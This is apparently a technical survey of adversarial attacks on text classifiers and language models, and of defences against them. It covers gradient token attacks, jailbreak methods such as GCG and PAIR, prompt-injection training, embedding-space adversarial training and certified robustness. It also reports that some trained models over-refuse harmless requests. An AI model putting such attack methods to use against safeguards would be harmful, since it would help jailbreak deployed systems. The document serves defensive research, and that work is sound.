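HotFlip's budget limits how many characters it may change, so it can't change everything at once as the pixel attack does. It chooses its changes by beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions at each step, and it recomputes the gradient after every change. With a beam of 10 and three changes, this takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes.

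Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that sorts news stories into four categories. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about a South African township changed the classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. With at most 10% of the characters changed, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of stories. People's median accuracy at classifying the stories fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

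The estimate takes little enough computation to use in adversarial training, which reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. To save time, the training attack made all its changes after a single gradient computation, so it was weaker than the beam search used in the test. Image networks trained on one-step attacks also remain vulnerable to stronger attacks.

A gradient describes the loss only near the current input, but a swap can move the input far away. Suppose the three items have one-number embeddings of 1, 2 and 5, and the loss at embedding e is 4 − (e − 3)². The slope of the loss at A is 4, and multiplying it by each embedding gives the gradient used above.

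| Item | Embedding | Gradient | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 16 | 0 |

Swapping to C overshoots the peak at 3 and does not raise the loss, while swapping to B would have raised it by 3. Encoded pixels are less exposed to this error because the attack may only use levels within ε. With 16 levels and the usual radius, a pixel can only move to a neighbouring level. A text attacker may be able to choose any item in the vocabulary, and the estimate favours distant ones.

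### Mixing items and rounding the result

A continuous relaxation replaces a discrete set with a continuous one so that an attacker can follow gradients. For one-hot vectors, the natural choice is the set of all probability vectors. Like a norm ball, this set contains every point between any two of its points. With three items, it is a triangle with one item at each corner.

Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent, also by Buckman and colleagues, uses this relaxation on encoded pixels:

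1. Give every level of every pixel value a random number u_j, called a logit.
2. Turn the logits into probabilities in proportion to exp(u_j/T), with zero for levels outside ε, and feed the network the mixture of codes with those probabilities.
3. Move each logit by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Lower the temperature T, which pushes the mixture towards a single level, and return to step 2. At the end, choose the level with the largest logit.

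Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built a similar attack for text. It has a logit for every vocabulary token at every position. At each step it adds Gumbel noise to the logits, converts them to probabilities, and feeds the model a mixture of token embeddings at each position, weighted by those probabilities. At a low temperature, the mixtures resemble tokens drawn at random from the distribution that the logits define. The attack thus optimises a distribution over texts, then draws up to 100 texts from it and stops at the first that the model misclassifies.

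On the same news dataset, this attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5%, while a strong earlier attack that used no gradients reduced it to 10.6%. Guo and colleagues took this as evidence that gradients can make text attacks as effective as image attacks, which routinely reduce accuracy to zero.

Rounding can still undo the increase in loss that the attacker achieved. In the three-item example, a mixture of half A and half C has embedding 3 and loss 4, the highest possible value. But A and C each have loss 0, so rounding to either one brings the loss back to 0. If the model makes an error whenever the loss exceeds 2, then B is an adversarial input, and the relaxation has led the search away from it.

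Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, measured how much this matters by attacking BERT with the same objective and three ways of converting token mixtures back to real tokens. Their method, MANGO, fixes one token, re-optimises the remaining mixtures to compensate for the damage, and repeats until every token is fixed. It starts with the position whose probabilities are most spread out, because fixing that one is likely to do the most damage and the other positions can still be adjusted.

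The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack, in per cent, on 1,000 examples from each dataset. The examples came from BERT's training data, where its accuracy before the attacks was at least 98.2%. The last row gives the best of three attacks that try substitutions without using gradients.

| Attack | News topics | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round all tokens at once | 43.7 | 30.5 | 35.1 |
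| Sample texts, as Guo and colleagues do | 12.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Round one token at a time | 2.7 | 0.3 | 8.5 |
| Best attack without gradients | 12.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

On news topics, the model kept 43.7% accuracy under attack by the first method, but another way of rounding brought this down to 2.7%, so testing only the first method would have overstated the model's robustness. In a comparison on nine film reviews, the first method had reached the best objective value before rounding. An attack without gradients did best on both kinds of review, so a successful search does not require gradients.

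The relaxation for pixels also underestimated what an attacker could do, although pixels have fewer options to search. Thermometer encoding appeared robust to attacks that used this relaxation until BPDA bypassed the encoding and passed gradients back to the pixel's brightness. Characters and words have no underlying ordered quantity like brightness, so discreteness obstructs gradient attacks on text in a way that it did not for encoded images.

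### What makes the search harder for text

The relaxation for text is also very large, because it needs one number for every vocabulary token at every position. A 50-token text with a vocabulary of 32,000 needs 1.6 million numbers, even though a successful attack may change only a few words. An encoded CIFAR-10 image with 16 levels needs at most 49,152. The image levels are also ordered, so rounding to the wrong neighbouring level still gives nearly the right change.

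*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces the search space by giving each position a short list of candidates from a masked language model. Each position has one variable for whether to change it and a separate set of variables for which candidate to use. The attack relaxes all of these variables to values between 0 and 1 and requires the position variables to add up to at most k, the number of edits allowed. These limits define a convex set, so the attack can take a gradient step and project back into the set, much as PGD does. It then uses the variables to sample actual edits and computes the loss on those, so it doesn't rely on the loss of a mixture of candidates.

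An image attacker usually only has to stay inside the norm ball, but a text attacker often also wants the sentence to read naturally. Guo and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the objective, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for text whose embeddings differ from those of the original. Without the first penalty, the attack changed "The European Commission" in a news story to "Thecom Commission".

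However, penalties discourage large changes without forbidding any, so they don't define an edit space, and the attack can accept more distortion to do more damage. The 3.5% is an upper bound on robust accuracy over all token replacements of the same length, but robust accuracy on that set is zero anyway, because an attacker could replace the whole story with another one. *TextGrad* at least limits the number of positions that may change to k.

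The penalties also allow some edits that probably change the right answer. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, one successful attack in the study by Guo and colleagues changes "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". In a separate test, people shown an original review beside an attacked one identified the attacked one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

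Tokenisation causes a smaller problem. A relaxation may choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which join to make "juicy". Given that word as text, the model's tokeniser may split it into "juic" and "y", so the model never receives the tokens the attack optimised. Guo and colleagues found such mismatches in about 2% of tokens and computed their results after retokenising the text, so their figures already include the effect.

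Insertions and deletions fit badly into either approach, because each gradient is computed for a particular position and either edit shifts everything after it. *HotFlip* treats an insertion as a chain of replacements within one word. Turning "film" into "firlm" replaces "l" with "r", "m" with "l", and an empty slot at the end with "m". The attack adds the estimates for the three replacements and divides by √6, since longer chains would otherwise have an advantage. The empty slots at the end of each word keep the rest of the sentence in place. The attacks by Guo and colleagues and by Gaiński and Bałazy only replace tokens, so they can't insert a "not" or search most of a Levenshtein ball.

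### Greedy search and its guarantee

Many text attacks are greedy. At each step they make the change that helps most, and they stop when the model errs or the budget runs out. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, asked when a greedy attack comes close to the best possible one. They proved that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

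Greedy search has a guarantee if the attack has diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the highest score an attacker can give the wrong label by changing only words in the set S. Then f is submodular if adding a word to a set never raises the score by more than adding the same word to a subset of it. If f is submodular and never falls as the set grows, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of words. For example, if the best five replacements would raise the score by 10, five greedy ones would raise it by at least 6.3.

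This guarantee doesn't ensure that greedy search will find an adversarial text when one exists, because a classifier's answer changes only at a threshold. If the attacker needs a gain of 8, greedy search might stop at 6.3 and miss a text that would have worked. But when greedy search fails, the guarantee can sometimes prove that no attack would succeed. If greedy search gains only 3, the best attack can gain at most 3/0.63, or about 4.7, so a model with a lead of 5 is safe on that text.

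Lei and colleagues claim that submodularity holds for two simplified networks. One is a recurrent network, which processes words in order and carries forward a summary, here a single number. The claim requires this network to have positive weights and a response that flattens as its input grows. The other is a convolutional network, which scores short windows of words and keeps the highest score.

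The second claim looks too broad. Suppose one window scores 5 and another scores 0, and an attacker can add 3 to the second window's score by changing either of two words in it. Changing one word leaves the highest score at 5, but changing both raises it to 6. The second change gains more than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The claim seems safe only when each window contains a single word. Real language models are much more complicated than either network, and words interact in similar ways in them, so the 63% figure probably doesn't apply.

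Greedy search works better in practice than in theory. Lei and colleagues compared three searches on a convolutional classifier, using the same candidate replacements for each and changing up to 20% of the words. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Search | Fake news | Spam | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates only | 12.8 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Greedy, testing each replacement | 28.4 | 24.9 | 45.0 |
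| Greedy, guided by the gradient | 45.4 | 45.3 | 55.9 |

The third method uses the gradient only to choose up to five words to change in each round. It then runs the classifier on combinations of their replacements and keeps the best. This makes sense because the gradient shows where the model is sensitive but predicts poorly what a particular replacement will do, as the overshoot in the three-item example showed. The method was also faster than ordinary greedy search, taking 0.31 seconds instead of 1.46 on the fake-news task.

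### When a search finds nothing

Every row in that experiment used the same set of permitted texts. The gradient method failed on 96.6% of spam-filter inputs, while the combined method succeeded on 45.3%. At least two fifths of the apparent robustness under the gradient method therefore came from its failure to find adversarial texts that existed. The combined method doesn't show that the remaining inputs are robust either.

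A failed search does not prove that a model has no adversarial input within a perturbation set, because the result also depends on the search algorithm and how long it ran. To prove that none exists, a defender needs a complete check, like the one Jones and colleagues made after encoding typos, or a mathematical bound. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the exact worst case is usually NP-hard to compute.

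Low success rates can also result from a small perturbation set. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted *HotFlip* to swap whole words, they required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they did not replace common grammatical words. With one or two swaps, they found adversarial versions of only 41 film-review sentences, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly. They concluded that such examples are less of a threat to word-level models. The later attacks on BERT had far more freedom to change words and succeeded on most inputs. A model can be fairly robust to a short list of synonyms but fragile under a longer one, so the two results are compatible.

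The distinction is especially important after adversarial training, because a model may learn to resist one attack in particular. Hou and colleagues tested a BERT model trained on examples from TextFooler, a synonym attack that uses no gradients. Training cut TextFooler's success rate from 82.8% to 43.6%, but *TextGrad*'s fell only from 93.5% to 81.8%, and that of the attack by Guo and colleagues from 85.7% to 79.7%. A report based on TextFooler alone would therefore have greatly overstated what the training achieved. The attacks use different candidate words, however, so better search can't explain the whole difference.

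### Weak optimisers as a line of defence

The slowness of text attacks might help defenders. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, argued that it could change which defences are worth having. Image researchers had largely given up on filters and preprocessing, because an attacker can include them in the objective and a continuous optimiser will defeat both the defence and the model. A text optimiser has fewer ways to adjust its input and needs much more computation. An image attack can succeed after one gradient computation, whereas the text attack in their study took 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimated the difference in computation at five to six orders of magnitude.

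In their experiments, a filter that rejected improbable text stopped nearly all the automatically generated attacks, and the optimiser lost most of its effect when it also had to get past the filter. The filter wrongly flagged about one ordinary request in ten, so they suggested using it to choose which text to check further.

They also proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget instead of the size of the perturbation. Under such a budget, a larger search space can leave an attacker on text with a worse result, because each extra token multiplies the number of possibilities while the number of evaluations stays fixed. In an image, a larger norm ball takes no more computation to search and can only help the attacker. However, a computing budget doesn't rule out successful attacks that the search missed, so a better algorithm can show that a robustness figure was too high even if the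 model and the budget stay the same.

Jain and colleagues wrote that text optimisers might or might not improve quickly, and that better ones would put language models back in the same situation as image models. Two years earlier, the attack by Guo and colleagues had already reduced a classifier's accuracy to a few per cent while keeping fluency and similarity penalties low, so discreteness alone doesn't prevent an optimiser from meeting several goals at once. However, an attacker has a precise goal when targeting a classifier, whereas Rando and colleagues point out that nobody has a formal loss that captures success against a language model's safeguards.

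Later evidence goes against relying on weak optimisers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to overcome twelve published defences of language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on text unreliable in October 2025, so better gradient search doesn't explain these results. They generally recommended methods that work on the text directly. The premise of the 2023 argument therefore held up, but it didn't provide the hoped-for protection because attackers had other ways to search.

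They also disagree with treating the computation an attack requires as security. Cryptography relies on computations that no existing machine can perform, and they think a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day offers no comparable protection. Jain and colleagues also have a point, since a defence that multiplies the computation required will deter some attackers. It is reasonable to count that as a practical benefit, provided nobody reports it as robust accuracy.

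Weak search is a problem for measuring robustness. Rando and colleagues observe that the strongest attacks on language models often come from human experts, whereas automated methods reliably beat people at attacking image classifiers. Human attackers are expensive and hard to standardise, so laboratories can't use them to test every model the way RobustBench uses AutoAttack.

Some of the usual checks for a faulty evaluation also stop working. One check is to remove the limit on the perturbation. Any image defence should then fail, because the attacker can substitute a picture from another class. The same check works for a text classifier, since an attacker can replace the whole text. But Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks on language models' safeguards often fail even with no limit on the input and no added defence. A low success rate in this check therefore doesn't show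 whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

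## Balls in embedding space as a substitute for edits

Gradient attacks on text have to end with real tokens, and they lose much of their effect in the conversion to tokens. A defender who only wants to train a model can skip the conversion, move the embeddings of a text by at most ε, and feed the resulting vectors straight into the network. This is the most literal way to give text a norm ball, since PGD works on it just as it does on images. But almost none of the perturbed inputs correspond to actual text.

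### A radius for every word

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, give a definition. A sentence x has n words with embeddings t₁, …, t_n, and another sentence x′ of the same length has embeddings t′₁, …, t′_n. Then x′ is an ε-bounded adversarial example for a classifier if:

- each embedding is within ε of the original, so ‖tᵢ − t′ᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i, and
- people give both sentences the same label, but the classifier gets x right and x′ wrong.

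Wang and colleagues chose embeddings because distortion is hard to measure on tokens and most word-substitution attacks already require a replacement to have a similar embedding. The limit on embedding distance applies to each word separately, so an attacker may change every word at once, much as the ℓ∞ rule allows a change to every pixel value. The definition requires the label to stay correct as a separate condition, whereas the image rule relies on a small radius to ensure this.

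In this definition x′ is still a sentence. Training methods drop that requirement and use any vectors inside the ball.

### What the ball contains

Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates and the vocabulary has four words:

| Word | Embedding | Distance from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| good | (3, 4) | 0 |
| great | (3, 5) | 1 |
| bad | (4.2, 4.9) | 1.5 |
| Tuesday | (0, 0) | 5 |

The coordinates are invented, but "bad" really can be close to "good", since people use the two words in similar sentences.

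A ball of radius 0.4 around "good" contains no other word, so nobody could type any of its other points. At radius 1 the ball takes in "great", at 1.5 it takes in "bad", which reverses a review, and at 5 it takes in "Tuesday". A radius between 1 and 1.5 would be ideal for this word, but the same radius might admit nothing around "film" and an antonym around "cheap". (Some proofs of robustness avoid this by drawing a box around the embeddings of a word's listed synonyms.)

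Insertions and deletions are outside the ball at any radius. "The film was good" has four embeddings, or eight numbers in this example, and "The film was not good" has ten. One list can't be subtracted from the other, so there is no difference to measure. Padding the shorter sentence with an empty slot at the end would make the lengths equal but would compare "good" with "not".

### Which word a perturbed embedding is closest to

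The halfway point between "good" and "great" is 0.5 from each, so rounding to the nearest word would undo every perturbation in a ball of radius 0.4.

In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often rounding has this effect in Llama 3.2 3B. They perturbed the embeddings with one gradient step at ε = 0.1, then matched each one to the vocabulary token with the highest cosine similarity. On six tasks, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines, every embedding still matched its original token. The original token's similarity exceeded the runner-up's by at least 0.07.

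The test was mild because ε limited the perturbation of the whole text, not of each word, and the average perturbation was about half as large as ε allowed. A per-word limit of the same size would permit much larger changes.

Embedding attacks can still greatly reduce a model's performance. With the tasks in a different order, a PGD attack on the embeddings lowered the model's average score from 53.2 to 32.3. A model can therefore be fragile at points in embedding space that don't correspond to any text, and making it robust at those points does not by itself protect it against a single changed word.

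### Cheap training for text classifiers

People train on these points anyway because finding them takes little compute. One gradient computation gives a direction for every embedding in the text, while a search over real words may have to run the model hundreds of times for one example.

Researchers applied this to BERT and similar models from about 2020, often to improve accuracy on ordinary text. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) tested how much it helps against synonym attacks by comparing FreeLB, a popular embedding-space method, with training on real substitutions. The table shows accuracy in per cent when an attacker may replace up to a tenth of the words. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole reviews, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

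| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1× |
| FreeLB | 82.1 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 1.8× |
| Eight random synonym variants per text | 83.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 8× |
| New synonym attacks at every step | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 271× |

FreeLB achieved over half of the best method's gain on IMDB and about a third on SST-2 and BoolQ, while adding only a tiny fraction as much computing time. But on SST-2 and BoolQ, replacing words with random synonyms, without any attack, did better than FreeLB.

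The comparison somewhat favours the last row, because that model had trained on one of the two attacks in the test. Against a genetic algorithm it had not trained on, it still scored 81.9% on IMDB, compared with 54.1% for ordinary training. For classifiers, then, embedding perturbations are a partial substitute for edits, and a good one only when computing time is limited.

### Continuous training of language models

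With language models, the aim is to preserve a refusal rather than a label. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. One standard attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. R2D2, an earlier method, ran GCG during training, which took 2,565 forward passes for each adversarial prompt.

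Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced this search with a ball around each token's embedding. Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request and a harmful answer to it.
2. In ten gradient steps, find a shift of at most ε for each token's embedding that makes the harmful answer more likely.
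3. With the shifted embeddings as input, adjust the weights to make a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

An attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes. One training update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2.

The radius was between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. For two tokens of average length, a shift of 10% can move one closer to the other than to its own starting point only if their cosine similarity is above 0.98. Few pairs of different words are likely to be that similar, so this training probably includes almost no word substitutions.

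Robustness nevertheless carried over to real text. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and average robustness to text attacks rose considerably in all of them. One version of Phi-3, trained with a variant of the method, resisted every attempt using three kinds of attack. Gemma gained no robustness from the same fine-tuning without perturbations, so the perturbations must have mattered. The transfer to text is surprising because GCG lengthens the prompt, which puts it outside the ball at any radius.

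PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the request, still succeeded often against Phi-3 and Mistral after CAT. The trained models also tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, including harmless ones, but to answer the same requests when they began with "Could you please", a rewording that, like PAIR's, falls outside the ball.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and they suggest using embedding attacks as a proxy for GCG because they take less compute. But their p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation of 0.99 across only four data points, all versions of Gemma. The success rates are better evidence, though they come from only 40 test prompts, so each prompt shifts the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

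### Balls around paraphrases

If a ball around the original prompt misses rewordings, a defender can reword the prompt first and put the ball around the result, as *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) does. Its perturbation set contains every x′ + δ where x′ is a paraphrase of the request and the ℓ2 norm of δ is at most ε. In training, half of the balls are around paraphrases and half around the original requests.

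Each model was attacked in several ways, and a request counted as broken if any attack worked. The table shows what percentage of the 40 requests were broken.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Embedding perturbations only (CAT) | 67.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| Perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 15 | 25 | 15 | 7.5 |

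The two partial methods fail against different attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 5% but PAIR's only from 82.5% to 72.5%. Training on paraphrases reduced PAIR's success rate to 50% but GCG's only to 67.5%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from training on both paraphrases and perturbations. In a version that used both but never combined them in one input, attacks succeeded on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama3. These results differ from MixAT's by three requests on Zephyr and five on Llama3.

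MixAT also makes models overcautious. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look risky, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 99.2% before training and 40.4% after. With CAT it complied with 52.4%, so both methods may appear robust partly because they make models refuse more often in general.

The two studies report different results even for the same attack on the same kind of model. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT on Zephyr. When Dékány and colleagues tested the released models, they got 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT, which reverses the ranking. PAIR depends on another language model and on many settings, so a difference in set-up could explain the reversal, but a single PAIR success rate is still weak evidence of how robust a model is.

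### The distribution gap

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the main weakness is where the balls are centred. PGD handles the search near each training prompt, but there are few of these prompts, and a request in the past tense or in another language may be far from all of them.

To find better centres, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it a harmful answer and had it fill in the prompt, a technique they call inpainting. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and ran continuous training around those. The table shows attack success rates (%) on Llama3-8B over 100 harmful behaviours. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt.

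| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Inpainted prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Inpainted prompts with perturbations | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

CAT looks almost perfect against GCG and Best-of-N but stops hardly any inpainted prompts. Training on inpainted prompts alone has the opposite weakness. Adding embedding perturbations to that training reduced the success of Best-of-N from 88% to zero, so the perturbations are clearly useful.

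The 36% probably makes the training look somewhat more effective than it is, because the training prompts come from the same technique as the strongest test attack. Natural prompts generated in a different way might expose new gaps in the defense. The CAT result doesn't have this problem, and it agrees with the PAIR results in *MixAT*. Both suggest that a ball protects against attacks tuned to one model's weaknesses near a known prompt, but much less against prompts that are worded differently.

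### A comparison with training on fixed text

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads. The model should ignore them and carry out the user's task. A simple defence is to train the model on injections built from a fixed template.

They added ten trainable embeddings to each of these injections and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model obey the injection. They tried three placements, which gives six configurations. All six use Llama 3.1 8B and the same training loss. The fixed attacks in the table are templates tested on 9,160 examples, and the adaptive attack tries up to 800 injections per example. MMLU-Pro is a general test of knowledge and reasoning. All figures are percentages.

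| Training | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1 | 100.0 | 46.5 |
| Fixed text | 1.8 | 89.1 | 46.7 |
| Embeddings at random places, 5 steps | 7.0 | – | 45.3 |
| Embeddings at random places, 10 steps | 4.4 | – | 40.4 |
| Embeddings between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3 | – | 45.2 |
| Embeddings between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2 | – | 25.9 |
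| Embeddings at the end, 5 steps | 4.4 | – | 46.7 |
| Embeddings at the end, 10 steps | 2.2 | – | 38.9 |
| Optimised text | 2.3 | 29.2 | 46.2 |

None of the six configurations beat fixed text, so Chen and colleagues gave up on embeddings and trained on text that another language model had optimised.

However, the success rates of fixed attacks are weak evidence against embeddings. Optimised text also did worse than fixed text on that measure, with 2.3% compared with 1.8%, yet it cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%. The fixed-attack results therefore can't show whether the embedding configurations resist adaptive attacks, and Chen and colleagues report no adaptive results for them. The loss of ability is stronger evidence against embeddings. Both configurations that reached 2.2% did much worse on MMLU-Pro, while optimised text barely lowered the score.

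### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the different baselines. Xhonneux and colleagues started from models with little resistance to attack, which left a lot of room for improvement. Chen and colleagues started from a defence that already stopped 98.2% of the attacks in their test, and asked whether embeddings could improve on it. Embedding training could easily be a large improvement over no defence without being any better than training on well-chosen text.

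The perturbations were also very different. CAT shifts the embeddings already in the prompt by a small, limited amount. *SecPO* inserts ten new vectors and states no ε for them, so they may move as far as the optimiser takes them in five or ten steps. This imitates an insertion, which the ball excludes, but the model may then learn to resist vectors unlike any real token. That could explain the loss of ability, though nobody has tested it. Hu and colleagues use an infinite radius and limit only the number of steps, yet their models kept nearly all of their MMLU accuracy, which is evidence against the missing bound being the only cause.

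The tasks may matter too. A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing more often, and the XSTest results suggest that some of the trained models do. But refusing is a poor defense against prompt injection, because the model still has a legitimate task to finish.

Training against shifts that correspond to no text can still help against real attacks. One plausible reason is that an appended string works by changing the network's internal signals for the rest of the prompt, and small shifts to the prompt's own embeddings can produce similar changes. Training against the shifts would then also make the network less sensitive to the string.

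Two theoretical results also show that protection can extend beyond the perturbations used in training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound on how badly text attacks can affect a model after embedding training, and the bound falls as the training radius grows. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a result that training against suffixes of a given length protects against suffixes up to a length on the order of its square. Neither result shows that protection extends to a reworded request.

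Embeddings have no standard ε, which makes these studies harder to compare. Xhonneux and colleagues measure ε per token, relative to the average embedding, while Liu and colleagues set one absolute limit for a whole text. What a given ε means also depends on the model's internal scale. If a developer multiplies all the embeddings of a simple network by ten and divides the first layer's weights by ten, the network gives the same output for every text, but a ball of radius 0.1 is now ten times smaller relative to the distances between words. The image radius doesn't have this problem because it is measured in pixel brightness.

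## Proving robustness over a norm ball and over a set of edits

Training on embedding balls or on real edits can make a model harder to attack, but a proof has to cover the whole perturbation set. If the set is small, a program can run the model on every member. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) did this for sentences from film reviews, where an attacker could replace up to three characters with neighbours on the keyboard. One sentence had 1,436,026 variants. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

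| Training | Clean | Under the HotFlip attack | On every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| HotFlip examples | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

After adversarial training, about two thirds of the sentences that HotFlip failed to break still had an adversarial variant. For example, HotFlip found none for "you've seen them a million times", but replacing "seen" with "sern" changes the model's prediction.

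Four typos already produced too many variants to check. Researchers have three main ways to prove robustness without listing the variants, including the interval bounds in the last row. They developed all three for images first.

### Boxes around pixels

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in a network can take. It suits images because an ℓ∞ ball is exactly a box, in which each value varies within its own range independently of the others.

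1. For a weighted sum, the highest possible result takes the top of each range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. The lowest result does the opposite.
2. For a ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero, apply the operation to both ends of the range.
3. Repeat this up to the final scores. If the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no image in the ball changes the label.

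The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be too wide. Suppose two internal values both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so developers train networks to keep the ranges narrow, by lowering the loss at the worst end of each range.

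### Boxes around synonyms

A word's synonyms are separate points in embedding space, so interval bound propagation (IBP) needs a box that encloses them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used the smallest such box, which spans the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate among the permitted words. Each word had up to eight permitted replacements.

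Suppose a word and its only synonym have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score is the sum of the two coordinates. Both words score 1. But each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1, so the box also contains (1, 1), which scores 2. If a score above 1.5 produces the wrong label, IBP can't prove that the swap is safe, even though it is.

The convex hull is tighter because it contains only mixtures of the permitted words. Here those mixtures form the line segment between the two points, and every point on it scores 1. A weighted sum reaches its maximum and minimum over a hull at the corners, so the hull gives the exact range of each sum in the first layer.

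Jia and colleagues kept the box and changed the embeddings to fit it. In the example, one could describe each word by the sum and difference of its coordinates. The words then become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the smallest box around them is the line segment between them. The score is now the first coordinate, which is 1 throughout the box. Jia and colleagues had the network learn a transformation of this kind, followed by a ReLU. Without it, they couldn't certify more than 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

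With it, their best network provably classified 74.2% of IMDB film reviews correctly under every combination of synonyms. The median review had 10^31 combinations. An attack left accuracy at 75.0%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Clean accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

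For a network trained on random synonyms, the same two figures were 0.3% and 35.2%. The low certified accuracy could come from loose ranges as well as from real errors, so the method provides very little information here.

Boxes also avoid the chaining that occurs when synonyms are clustered. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Each box belongs to one word in one text, so "picture" can replace "film" and "drawing" can replace "picture" without all three sharing the same code.

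Jia and colleagues compare their attacker to an ℓ∞ attacker, who may change every coordinate slightly. The comparison is fair when each word has a short list of synonyms and the attacker may replace every word. An attacker who may replace only a few words, but with any others, corresponds to an ℓ0 ball instead, and boxes work much less well for that ball.

### When an attacker can replace anything

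Suppose an attacker may replace one character, at any position, with any other. A box covering all these edits must allow the whole alphabet at every position. Because a box treats positions independently, it can't express the rule that only one may change, so it contains every string of that length, including strings with a different right answer. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* points out that this makes verification impossible even for a single edit.

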